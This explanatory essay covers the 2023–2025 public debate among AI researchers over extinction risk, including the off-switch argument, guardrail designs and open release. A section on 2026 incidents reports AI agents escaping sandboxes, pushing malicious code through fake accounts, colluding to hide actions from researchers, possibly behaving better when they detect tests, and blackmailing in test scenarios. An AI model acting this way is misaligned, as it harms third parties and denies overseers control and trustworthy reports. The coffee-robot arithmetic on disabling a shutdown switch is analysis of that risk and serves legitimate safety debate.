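# Public arguments among AI researchers on social media over extinction risk, 2023 to 2025

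## The researchers, the platforms and the order of events

Between 2023 and 2025, a handful of well-known figures in artificial intelligence (AI) argued in public about whether the technology could wipe out humanity. They argued mostly on X, called Twitter until July 2023, and on Facebook. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng thought the fear was unfounded or exaggerated, while Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the risk was serious.

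The arguments were set off by large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022. An LLM is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. During training, a computer adjusts the weights until the network becomes good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. To answer a question, the network predicts one piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and predicts again. Deep learning is the branch of AI that builds neural networks with many layers, including LLMs.

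Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. The participants often used the wider term "existential risk" instead, which also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential or control of their affairs. A person can think extinction very unlikely but a permanent loss of control quite likely, so it matters which of the two a post was about.

### The participants

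Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Some press reports date the award to 2019, when they received it. The three had been friends and allies for decades.

Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1980s. At the start of 2023 he was 75 and a vice president and engineering fellow at Google. In an interview that spring he said it was "not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity. He had only recently come to think so. O'Brien (2023) reported in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings* that Hinton had changed his mind about how well the systems could reason.

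Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder and scientific director of Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. O'Brien noted that he was the only one of the three who had not taken a job with a tech giant. His main concern in early 2023 was misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, though he described himself as "pretty much aligned" with Hinton.

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, Facebook's parent company, and a professor at New York University. He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected it to take many years and trusted engineers to make the machines safe along the way, as they had with jet engines. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, quoted him calling the idea that AI posed a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous".

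Ng co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, in 2011. By 2023 he ran DeepLearning.AI, an online teaching company, and wrote for its newsletter, *The Batch*. That April he said AI escaping human control would remain implausible for decades, perhaps centuries.

Tegmark and Yudkowsky came from outside deep learning. Tegmark was a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had later taken up machine learning research. He was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Yudkowsky held no university post. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and had been writing about the dangers of AI for about twenty years. By 2023 he expected that if anyone used the methods of the time to build an AI much smarter than humans, everyone would die.

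### The order of events

Two public documents from the spring of 2023 recur in the exchanges. The first is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually called the pause letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose the pause if the laboratories could not agree to it quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules for independent experts to audit. The letter listed propaganda, lost jobs and "loss of control of our civilization" among its concerns, but did not use the word "extinction". It eventually drew 31,810 signatures, including those of Bengio and Elon Musk. Hinton, who was still at Google, did not sign.

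The later document is a single 22-word sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. It did not demand a pause or a law, which probably made it easier to sign. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose laboratories the pause letter had asked to stop. The press release also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed.

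The main events ran as follows:

- 22 March 2023: the date on the pause letter, which reached the press a week later.
- 29 March 2023: Yudkowsky argues in *Time* magazine that six months is far too little and calls for an indefinite worldwide halt.
- Early April 2023: Ng and LeCun set out their objections to the pause in an online video conversation.
- Late April 2023: LeCun and Yudkowsky argue on X about whether smarter-than-human AI threatens humanity.
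- 1 May 2023: *The New York Times* reports that Hinton has left Google.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- 22 June 2023: Bengio and Tegmark face LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in the Munk Debate, a ticketed public debate in Toronto.
- 19 September 2023: LeCun testifies to the US Senate's intelligence committee in favour of sharing code and trained models openly.
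- October 2023: LeCun and Bengio argue on Facebook about safety, governance and open release.
- 29 October 2023: Tegmark and LeCun clash on X over corporate lobbying.
- Around 31 October 2023: Hinton, Ng and LeCun dispute one another's claims about the motives behind the warnings, mostly on X.
- November 2023: Hinton and LeCun continue on X.
- Autumn 2025: the Future of Life Institute publishes a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.
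- 19 November 2025: LeCun announces on Facebook that he will leave Meta at the end of the year to start a company.

Two of the job changes matter for later arguments about motive. Hinton said he resigned so that he could speak freely. According to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets* (2023), an item in Ng's newsletter, he added on X that Google had acted responsibly. LeCun was a senior Meta employee throughout the 2023 argument. According to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025), he had been there since 2013, and Meta planned to be a partner in his new company.

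### How X and Facebook carry an argument

On X, a user can answer someone with a reply, which sits underneath the original post, or a quote post, which reproduces the original post with the user's comment attached. According to X's *About different types of posts*, a reply appears in the home timeline of people who follow both parties, and anyone else sees it there only if X's software rates it as relevant. A quote post goes out to the writer's own followers like any other post. So when LeCun replied to Hinton, he spoke mainly to people who followed both of them. When he quoted Hinton, he showed Hinton's words to his own followers outside the original conversation, and any discussion that followed took place under his post instead of Hinton's.

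Following an account is also only part of what decides who sees a post. In 2023 Twitter's engineers described how the "For You" feed worked. Software first gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each user, on average half of them from accounts the user did not follow. A neural network then estimated how likely the user was to like, repost or reply to each one. The software multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results:

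score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Twitter's ranking formula favoured argument because it gave replies far more weight than likes or reposts. Messing reported in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that a like counted for half a repost, a reply for 27 reposts, and a reply that the original author responded to for 75. A 1 per cent chance that a reader would reply therefore added as much to a post's score as a 54 per cent chance that the reader would like it. When a famous researcher answered his critics, he produced the kind of engagement that carried the most weight.

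That does not show how far any one post travelled. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, noted that the company had already changed the published formula once within weeks, and that platforms often adjust such weights. The company multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but he warned against assuming that this gave them two to four times the audience, which only the company had the data to determine.

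On Facebook, comments appear under the post they respond to, so a reader can follow an argument on one page. The person who writes the post chooses whether the public or only friends can see it. VentureBeat reported that LeCun's October 2023 post drew more than 150 comments, many from notable people in AI, including a reply from Bengio.

However, the person who starts a Facebook thread has some influence over it. Facebook ranks the comments on public posts by people with many followers. Under a change that Meta announced in *Making Public Comments More Meaningful* (2019), comments become more prominent when the person who wrote the post responds to them, or when they come from that person's friends. The objections that visitors to LeCun's page saw first therefore depended partly on which ones he had answered. Facebook's main feed resembles X's in that its software, according to Meta, predicts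 whether a post will start a back-and-forth discussion.

The platforms once had very different limits on post length. Facebook has allowed 63,206 characters since 2011, and the Los Angeles Times calculated that a novel would fit into nine such posts (*Facebook increases limit on status updates to 63,206 characters*, 2011). The standard limit on X is 280, but X began raising it for paying users before any of these exchanges took place. Subscribers got 4,000 characters in the week of 9 February 2023 (Barnett, 2023, *Twitter Blue users to get 4,000-character tweets, which may further irk advertisers*). Their limit rose to 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, on 14 April (Engadget, *Twitter increases paid users’ tweet limit to 10,000 characters*) and to 25,000 on 20 June (Social Media Today).

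When LeCun and Yudkowsky argued in late April, subscribers could already write posts, replies and quote posts as long as a short essay, and anyone could read them. Many of the posts in the dispute were one-liners, but one of Yudkowsky's answers to LeCun was long enough for a reader to call it a wall of text. The feed showed only the opening of a long post, and readers had to tap to see the rest, so the first few lines still mattered a lot.

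### The surviving record

No complete archive of these exchanges is publicly available. X made one hard to build when it raised the price of outside researchers' data access in early 2023, to about $500,000 a year by Messing's account. The surviving record is in news reports, transcripts that readers copied onto discussion forums, and scattered collections of posts.

News reports are the best source for dates, but journalists often embedded posts in their articles without quoting them, so an article may lose the wording if someone deletes the post. In its story on the late October exchanges, VentureBeat embedded LeCun's answer to Hinton and one of Hinton's to LeCun, with only a line of introduction for each. Reporters also made mistakes. In covering the clash between Tegmark and LeCun, DailyAI listed Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who had called for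 a pause in March. They had actually signed the May extinction statement, which did not call for a pause.

The forum transcripts preserve more of the back-and-forth, but the people who made them had usually taken a side. One blogger copied out the April exchange between LeCun and Yudkowsky because he had not seen anyone else preserve it, and on the same page he described LeCun's position as nonsense. A reader objected that a linked post did not support the view the blogger attributed to LeCun, and the blogger changed the line. Such transcripts are useful for the wording of posts, but the summaries around them need checking against what the participants wrote.

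A third source is *Yann_LeCun_Tweets*, a file of 406 of LeCun's posts, hosted on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share data. Each entry gives the text, the number of likes and the post LeCun was answering, if any, but no date. Some entries can be dated by their content, such as those about the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The file doesn't name the people LeCun was answering. One entry sets his words beside a warning about "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)", and VentureBeat's report identifies Ng as its author. The entries average about 250 characters, including the post being answered, so the file can hold few of LeCun's longer posts in full. It also omits other people's replies to him.

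## Would AI systems resist human control?

Both camps expected machines to become more intelligent than people eventually, but they disagreed about whether people could still correct them or switch them off. LeCun thought a machine would pursue only what its designers built it to pursue, so it would rebel only if somebody built it to. Yudkowsky, Hinton and Bengio thought a capable machine might resist its operators even if nobody had intended it to, because resisting would help it finish the job they had given it.

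The fear that AI systems would resist human control is based on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all gain from staying switched on and acquiring resources. For example, a system that trades shares and one that looks for new medicines would both stop working if someone unplugged them, and both could do more with more computers.

### The 2019 debate over a coffee robot

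LeCun had been arguing against this fear long before ChatGPT. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quoted a Facebook post in which LeCun wrote that a robot takeover would need many stupid engineering mistakes at once. LeCun compared it to building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn the engine off. He said the passage was not really serious, but he was still using the brakes comparison three years later.

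An earlier version of the 2023 arguments took place on LeCun's Facebook page in the autumn of 2019. In the opinion piece *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. When LeCun posted a link, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, replied in the comments. A reader later copied the thread to a forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

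Russell asked the others to imagine a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person nearby will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell set this up as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the chance of each result and the reward. He said the best plan for fetching the coffee includes pressing the button, even if the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

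Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five answers:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
- Nobody would be stupid enough to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.
- Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective when they saw bad behaviour.
- Even the most intelligent machine would be open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
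- A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Zador added that killing people would rarely be the robot's best plan, since people might retaliate. He said a robot powerful enough not to care about retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's argument gives good reason to doubt that the robot would kill, but people would still have no control over it.

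In the thread, LeCun said that people routinely correct badly chosen objectives. He gave the example of his employer, Facebook, which he said had stopped using clicks to decide what to show users once the side effects became clear. Russell said this proved his own point, because Facebook's engineers were not stupid and had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought the case was unremarkable because the company had noticed the problem and fixed it.

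LeCun and Russell were both right about Facebook, but the example does little to settle their argument. A feed-ranking program does not foresee that engineers will change its objective, and it cannot stop them. The successful corrections LeCun cited involved systems of that kind, while Russell was worried about systems that could plan ways to avoid correction.

LeCun also claimed that a threat to all of humanity would have to be designed to be one. Russell responded by asking whether anyone had designed climate change. He said people had created corporations to make profits, and some of these had then outmanoeuvred everyone else for decades.

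By the end, LeCun saw agreement between the two sides that nobody can predict all the consequences of a set of incentives, and that people must therefore be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever something goes wrong. He still disagreed about how likely someone was to accidentally build a system that could threaten humanity and whose objective nobody could change. Bengio suspected that the two sides also differed over how much risk was tolerable. He wrote that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not, given what was at stake.

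### The arithmetic of an off switch

A small calculation makes Russell's point easier to check. Suppose a robot earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 for not finishing. There is a 20 per cent chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected scores are:

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

disable the switch: 1 × 1 = 1

Disabling the switch raises the robot's score from 0.8 to 1. If the designers subtract a penalty for disabling it, the robot does better by leaving the switch alone when the penalty exceeds 0.2. More generally, the penalty must exceed the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task.

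That proves only that a machine can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. LeCun is right that machines lack evolved instincts, but the calculation does not depend on them.

The result depends on several assumptions. The robot must plan ahead and choose whatever has the highest expected score. It must know that the switch exists and have some way to disable it, and disabling it must raise the robot's expected score overall. Its reward must depend only on the task. A real coffee machine meets almost none of these conditions. LeCun made a version of this objection in 2019, when he pointed out that the AI systems of the day finished training in advance and then ran without using any objective. He thought nobody yet had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world.

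In this example, LeCun's safeguards would work with a penalty of 0.3 for disabling the switch. But if the same robot later takes on a task worth 10, it gains 2 by disabling the switch, and that penalty no longer deters it. The designers would have to foresee the largest stakes the robot might ever face, or else forbid disabling the switch outright. LeCun is right that the robot can be turned off after it delivers the coffee, but the work of a system that runs a factory or a research programme has no such endpoint.

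Russell preferred a different remedy, which Bengio said in the thread that he liked: make the machine uncertain about what people want. Suppose the robot believes that its owner will reach for the switch only if finishing the task would do harm, and that the harm would count as −2. The 20 per cent chance of a shutdown is then a 20 per cent chance that the task has gone wrong:

leave the switch alone: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

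disable the switch: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4

The robot does better with a working switch when its owner's intervention protects what the robot is trying to achieve. This holds only as long as the robot thinks its owner may know something it doesn't. A robot that was wrongly confident of its own judgement would calculate that it could do better without a working switch.

The coffee robot example covers only one goal, but instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals. The usual argument for this wider claim is based on counting. A situation might have ten possible endings, one in which the system is off and nine that it can reach only by staying on. If the system's preferred ending were chosen at random, there would be a nine in ten chance that it required the system to stay on. With a thousand possible endings, the chance would be 999 in 1,000.

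The best reply to the counting argument is that designers do not choose goals at random. Whether AI systems would resist human control then depends on how reliably designers can give them the goals they choose.

### LeCun and Yudkowsky in April 2023

When LeCun and Yudkowsky argued about extinction risk on X in late April 2023, LeCun first told Yudkowsky to stop, saying his scaremongering was already hurting people. Yudkowsky answered that anyone pushing AI past human intelligence could not claim to be endangering no one. LeCun said that reading Yudkowsky's work was making people depressed and that others might turn violent.

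A reader then brought up a podcast on which Yudkowsky was asked for advice for high-school students and said they should not expect to live long. LeCun added that a student had written to him after becoming deeply depressed over predictions of an AI apocalypse.

Yudkowsky first said that LeCun was a senior employee of Facebook's owner, and that Facebook had contributed to plenty of teenage depression. He acknowledged that this could not justify his own conduct. His main reply was that if an asteroid were falling towards the Earth, the risk of depressing teenagers would be no reason to hide the news, so what mattered was whether the asteroid existed. LeCun replied that scaremongering about an asteroid that did not exist would depress people for nothing. He defended Facebook as a useful service whose side effects, like those of cars, needed reducing.

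Yudkowsky had the stronger argument here. A student's distress is a reason to speak carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the warning is true, and LeCun's answer about the missing asteroid assumed the point in dispute. LeCun later made the charge more carefully. According to The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, he accepted that fear is no reason to dismiss a risk and can even help people focus on solutions, but he objected that prophecies of doom made people feel helpless and stop looking for them. According to Fortune, he was still talking about depressed high-school students in 2026.

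LeCun offered corporate law as a model for controlling AI. Companies are already more powerful than any individual, he said, and people write laws to steer what they pursue. He had made the argument in more detail in 2019, when he said that laws and fines change the incentives of people and companies. Machines should be easier to govern, in his view, because engineers can alter a machine's objective directly, whereas legislators can influence a company only from outside. He also conceded then that governing corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and called those failures a more immediate existential threat than AI.

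Yudkowsky denied that companies were superhuman in the way that mattered. He said that all of Meta's employees, armed with spears, could overrun one defender with a spear, but he doubted that together they were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. He wrote that people "scale very poorly", and cited the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a huge group of players who pooled their efforts and had strong advisers.

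Yudkowsky's chess example somewhat favors his argument, because chess players make one move at a time and ten thousand people can't make more moves than one. A company building cars or running a shipping network can do thousands of things at once, so it outperforms any individual. The example fits better where a single insight decides the outcome, such as finding a loophole or a security flaw, and those are the abilities that would help a machine escape control.

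The comparison with companies has a second weakness. Laws restrain a company because it consists of people, who can go to prison, talk to journalists or refuse an order, and because the state is stronger than the company. Laws worked poorly where the state was weak or far away. The East India Company, for example, raised its own armies and took over much of India. Corporate law developed through a long series of such failures. This history fits LeCun's general view of learning from mistakes, as long as people survive each mistake with enough power to correct the next one.

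This is why the speed of progress mattered so much to both men. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human ability to far beyond it within, say, days or weeks. If one happened, legislators and engineers would have no time to learn from small failures before they faced a large one. LeCun called this "utterly impossible". The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun gave his reason more fully in Seoul in October 2026. He argued that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system that dominates humanity cannot appear suddenly.

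Gradual progress so far makes a jump in capability within days less likely, but not impossible. The argument for risk also doesn't depend on a jump that fast. In 2019 Bengio described a slower route, in which agents get better at exploiting gaps in their objectives as they become more capable, and each mistake does more harm, so society has less and less warning before a serious one. Russell's example of climate change involved decades of warning.

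LeCun may have underestimated how many people shared the concern. In a Facebook discussion with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in the same week, he said he thought neither Bengio nor Hinton saw a significant chance of AI killing everyone. Aaronson pointed out that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had called such an outcome "not inconceivable". In reply, LeCun distinguished worries about political, economic and environmental disruption from fear of an uncontrollable hard takeoff. Five weeks later, both Bengio and Hinton had signed a statement about extinction.

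### The argument in three premises

Taken together, the posts by Yudkowsky, Russell and Bengio amount to an argument with three premises:

1. Most goals give a capable system a reason to stay switched on and to gain resources.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its designers intended.
3. People may not notice a failure, or may not manage to stop it, in time.

If all three hold, someone could build a system that resists correction, and people could fail to regain control of it. But a machine can make its off switch useless without killing anyone, as in Zador's force field example. The argument for extinction must also assume that the machine would treat people as a continuing threat or use up what they need to live.

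LeCun responded to the claim that AI systems would try to stay switched on and gain resources by arguing that intelligence does not produce a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. He pointed to orangutans, which are clever but live mostly alone and do not try to dominate one another. He also thought that subgoals, which an agent wants only as a means to something else, drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in desires. These observations about animals are reasonable, but the off-switch argument applies to machines that calculate which action will best serve a single fixed objective, and orangutans do not do that. LeCun's stronger point was that no such machine existed in 2019, though this did not settle what would happen when someone built one.

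He answered the worry about training by saying that designers choose the objectives. With an LLM, they do so only indirectly. Developers have people or software score the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a model can get a high score by misleading the person scoring it, training rewards that too. Engineers don't write the goal into the network, and nobody can work it out just by inspecting the weights.

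LeCun agreed with much of this, and it was one of his reasons for thinking LLMs were the wrong design. He did say in Seoul that developers could adjust them to avoid dangerous answers. So his confidence that designers would choose good objectives applied largely to machines that nobody had yet built.

He replied to the fear that people would fail to stop a dangerous system in time by saying that they wouldn't deploy one. In April 2023, he wrote that until someone had a half-credible design for human-level AI, people were "discussing the sex of angels", a phrase he had already used in the 2019 thread. In his view, at worst engineers would fail to make the machines safe and would leave them switched off. He repeated the point in Paris that June by asking how anyone could have explained in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that nobody had invented turbojets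 at the time and that engineers later made them extremely reliable.

The comparison is partly fair, because nobody can write a detailed safety plan for an unknown machine, and safety engineering usually improves alongside the technology. But "we won't deploy them" is a prediction that every company and government that might build such a system would recognise the danger and give up whatever it hoped to gain. In 2019 Bengio had already asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily.

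In an interview with TIME, LeCun said "the Eliezer Yudkowskys of the world" believe that someone might get an AI system's design slightly wrong, turn the system on and cause a disaster. That is a fair summary of Yudkowsky's view, since he thinks there would be no second attempt. Bengio's version of the risk is harder to dismiss because it requires only a series of mistakes that do more harm as the machines improve.

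### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun did more than reject the argument. He proposed a design that he thought would avoid the problem, and he called it objective-driven AI. An LLM does not check the text it produces against any stated goal. LeCun's system would use a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after each possible action. It would search for a sequence of actions that achieves a set task without breaking certain limits, which he called guardrails. In symbols, the system chooses actions a₁, a₂, … , aₙ so as to

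minimise C(s₁, s₂, … , sₙ)

subject to gᵢ(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every guardrail i and every step t,

where sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).

The state of the world is s, and its present state is s₀. The world model f predicts the next state from the previous one and the action taken. C measures how far the predicted states fall short of completing the task. Each g measures one kind of danger, and a value above zero means the plan violates that guardrail. For a kitchen robot, one guardrail might limit how fast a knife can move when a person is near. The robot would discard any plan that it predicted would exceed that speed, even if the plan would get dinner ready sooner.

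A guardrail handles the off switch better than a penalty does. If a guardrail forbids interfering with the switch, the robot rejects every plan that does so, however much the task is worth. The system also checks its limits each time it acts, so engineers do not have to rely on good behaviour learned in training carrying over to new situations. If the guardrails and the predictions are right, the design keeps the system within its limits.

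Bengio objected that people specify goals badly and that systems can acquire implicit goals nobody wrote down. A rule against touching the switch does not cover persuading the owner to leave the house or starting a second copy of the program on another computer. The designers could add both to the list, but they would have to think of every such route before the machine found it. Richard Mallah, Russell's colleague in the 2019 thread, also objected that there are too many exceptions to write down.

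LeCun proposed that AI systems learn part of their objective from people, as children learn manners, and that other AI systems help set it. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network produces images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who had helped invent GANs, did not find the comparison reassuring. He said that networks trained to judge outputs tend to be biased. If engineers hold the discriminator fixed while they improve the network that produces images, that network ends up making one kind of image that happens to pass as real.

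The same problem affects any planner that searches through many plans and relies on a learned guardrail to reject harmful ones. Suppose a system considers a million plans, 1,000 of which would hurt someone, and its guardrail rejects 99 per cent of the harmful ones. Ten harmful plans get through, along with 999,000 safe ones. A plan picked at random from these would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being harmful, but the system picks the plan that best meets its objective. If harmful shortcuts tend to score well on that objective, the system could choose one of those ten every time. Errors in the world model cause the same problem, because the guardrails apply only to what the system predicts will happen.

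None of this makes LeCun's design worse than an LLM. Explicit limits are easier to inspect and correct than behavior encoded across billions of weights, and Bengio said he had some hope for learned objectives. But LeCun was wrong to treat the hard part as finished once the design included guardrails. The guarantee covers only the states the system predicts and the limits people write down, and the dispute had always been about how those differ from what people want.

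### Maternal instincts and Scientist AI

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because machines much smarter than people would find ways around any such attempt. He suggested giving them something like maternal instincts, since a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controlled a more intelligent one. The proposal brought him closer to LeCun than he had been for some time.

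LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of objective-driven AI. Engineers would hardwire the system so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, within guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the most important guardrails, with many simpler ones below them, such as not running people over. He said these built-in guardrails would be the equivalent of the instincts evolution gave animals.

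Hinton and LeCun now agreed that intelligence would not make a machine kind and that its makers would have to build concern for people into it. But LeCun's reply did not address a serious difference between them. He put submission at the top of his list, and Hinton had just said that submission would not work. A mother responds to her baby's crying, but she also decides where the baby goes and constantly overrules it. A machine like that might keep people safe while leaving them little say in what happened to them. Hinton also admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts, whereas LeCun regarded the task as engineering.

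Bengio proposed a third approach, building AI without goals. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reported his warning that companies racing for dominance could create machines with "preservation goals" of their own. He calls his alternative Scientist AI. It would explain the world without acting in it, developing competing explanations of the evidence, tracking how likely each one was and answering questions with probabilities. Switching it off would not interfere with any goal, because it would have none.

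Bengio also wants to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next step would cause serious harm, and software would block the step if the chance was too high. Because the Scientist AI would also report its uncertainty, the guardrail could block a plan if the risk was unclear, while an ordinary learned guardrail might approve the same plan by mistake.

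Bengio's Scientist AI removes the motive to resist human control, but the proposal has two obvious difficulties. A company could restore that motive by turning the system into an agent, repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. Companies also earn money from systems that get things done, so a safer system that only answers questions may lose out to a riskier one that acts. LeCun's design accepts that people will want machines to pursue goals and tries to limit how they do it.

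### The incidents of 2026

For most of the dispute, neither side could cite many real cases. That changed in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at several organisations attacked real targets outside the tests. These agents were LLMs that carried out tasks by running programs and using the internet. Some broke out of a sandbox, a closed computer environment meant to contain what runs inside it.

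The best-documented case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In July, its staff gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a common type of hacking exercise, in which it had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In the worst run, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

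According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people or organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that UK AISI staff reviewed 122 runs by several models and found 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

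In the same month, hundreds of OpenAI's agents carried out a coordinated attack on the company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that the incidents alarmed many researchers at the AI labs.

LeCun was not alarmed. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) quoted him as saying that the agents "are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and that the sandboxes "were leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents entirely preventable and blamed poor supervision and a lack of security knowledge at the laboratories. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had likewise blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face.

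Much of the evidence supports him. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking, and it acknowledged that these choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Four earlier incidents involving Claude models fit his account even better. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. A model that attacks a real company in those circumstances may have believed what its testers told it.

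*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reported Hinton's view that current systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that they can derive subgoals nobody asked for. He said that OpenAI had told its agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that the agents had also worked out how to cooperate and had conspired to hide what they were doing from the researchers.

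LeCun's phrase about agents doing what people asked fits Mythos 5's final goal but not its methods. Nobody at the institute asked it to invent people and pressure a stranger. It did so because this looked like a way to get the data. Russell had said trouble would arise this way, when a capable system given a harmless task takes a harmful step that happens to help.

Mistaken belief does not explain all of the attacks either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulated copies of the test and studied the model's written reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though less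 often.

The incidents are weaker evidence about resistance to control. Mythos 5 overstepped its task, but the reports do not describe it trying to prevent a shutdown. Hinton mentioned cases more relevant to the off-switch argument, in which an AI tried to blackmail a person who threatened its task. The best known took place in fictional scenarios written by testers.

The record is mixed on whether people would notice a failure in time. The institute's security team spotted data leaving a test system on 28 July and published a report a week later. Anthropic was slower, and a break-in by one of its own models went unnoticed for about seven months. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it came across more transcripts that the search had missed, and in them it found a fourth incident, the January break-in. It then searched some 481 million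 transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had carried out further hacks, some of them after it had added safeguards in response to the attack on Hugging Face.

LeCun could fairly reply that this is how engineers make a technology safe. People discovered small failures and repaired the sandboxes. Newer models also behaved better in the investigators' tests. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about why. The improvement might have come from better training, or the newer models might have been quicker to recognise that they were being tested. The engineers who made turbojets reliable never had to consider the second possibility, because an engine cannot detect a test.

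## Should powerful models be released openly?

The laboratories could respond to the incidents of 2026 because they still ran the models themselves. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can watch what users ask for, block an account, retrain the model or switch it off. If it publishes the weights, it gives up most of that control, because anyone can download a copy, run it in private and change it. Participants usually called this "open source", but "open release" is more exact, since companies often publish the weights without the training data.

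Meta made open release a topic of active debate in July 2023 with Llama 2, an LLM that people could download free for research or business. OpenAI charged for GPT-4 and kept its weights secret. Fast Company Middle East reported that LeCun welcomed Meta's decision as the only way to stop a small group of Silicon Valley engineers from controlling the technology.

### The Facebook thread of October 2023

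In October 2023 LeCun called on a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers to speak up, in a post on Facebook and X. He was addressing people who did not believe in extinction scenarios, or who thought that humans could make AI powerful, reliable and safe, and that open-source platforms were the best way to do so. The post gave no evidence that they were a majority. The Hugging Face file of his posts includes the X version.

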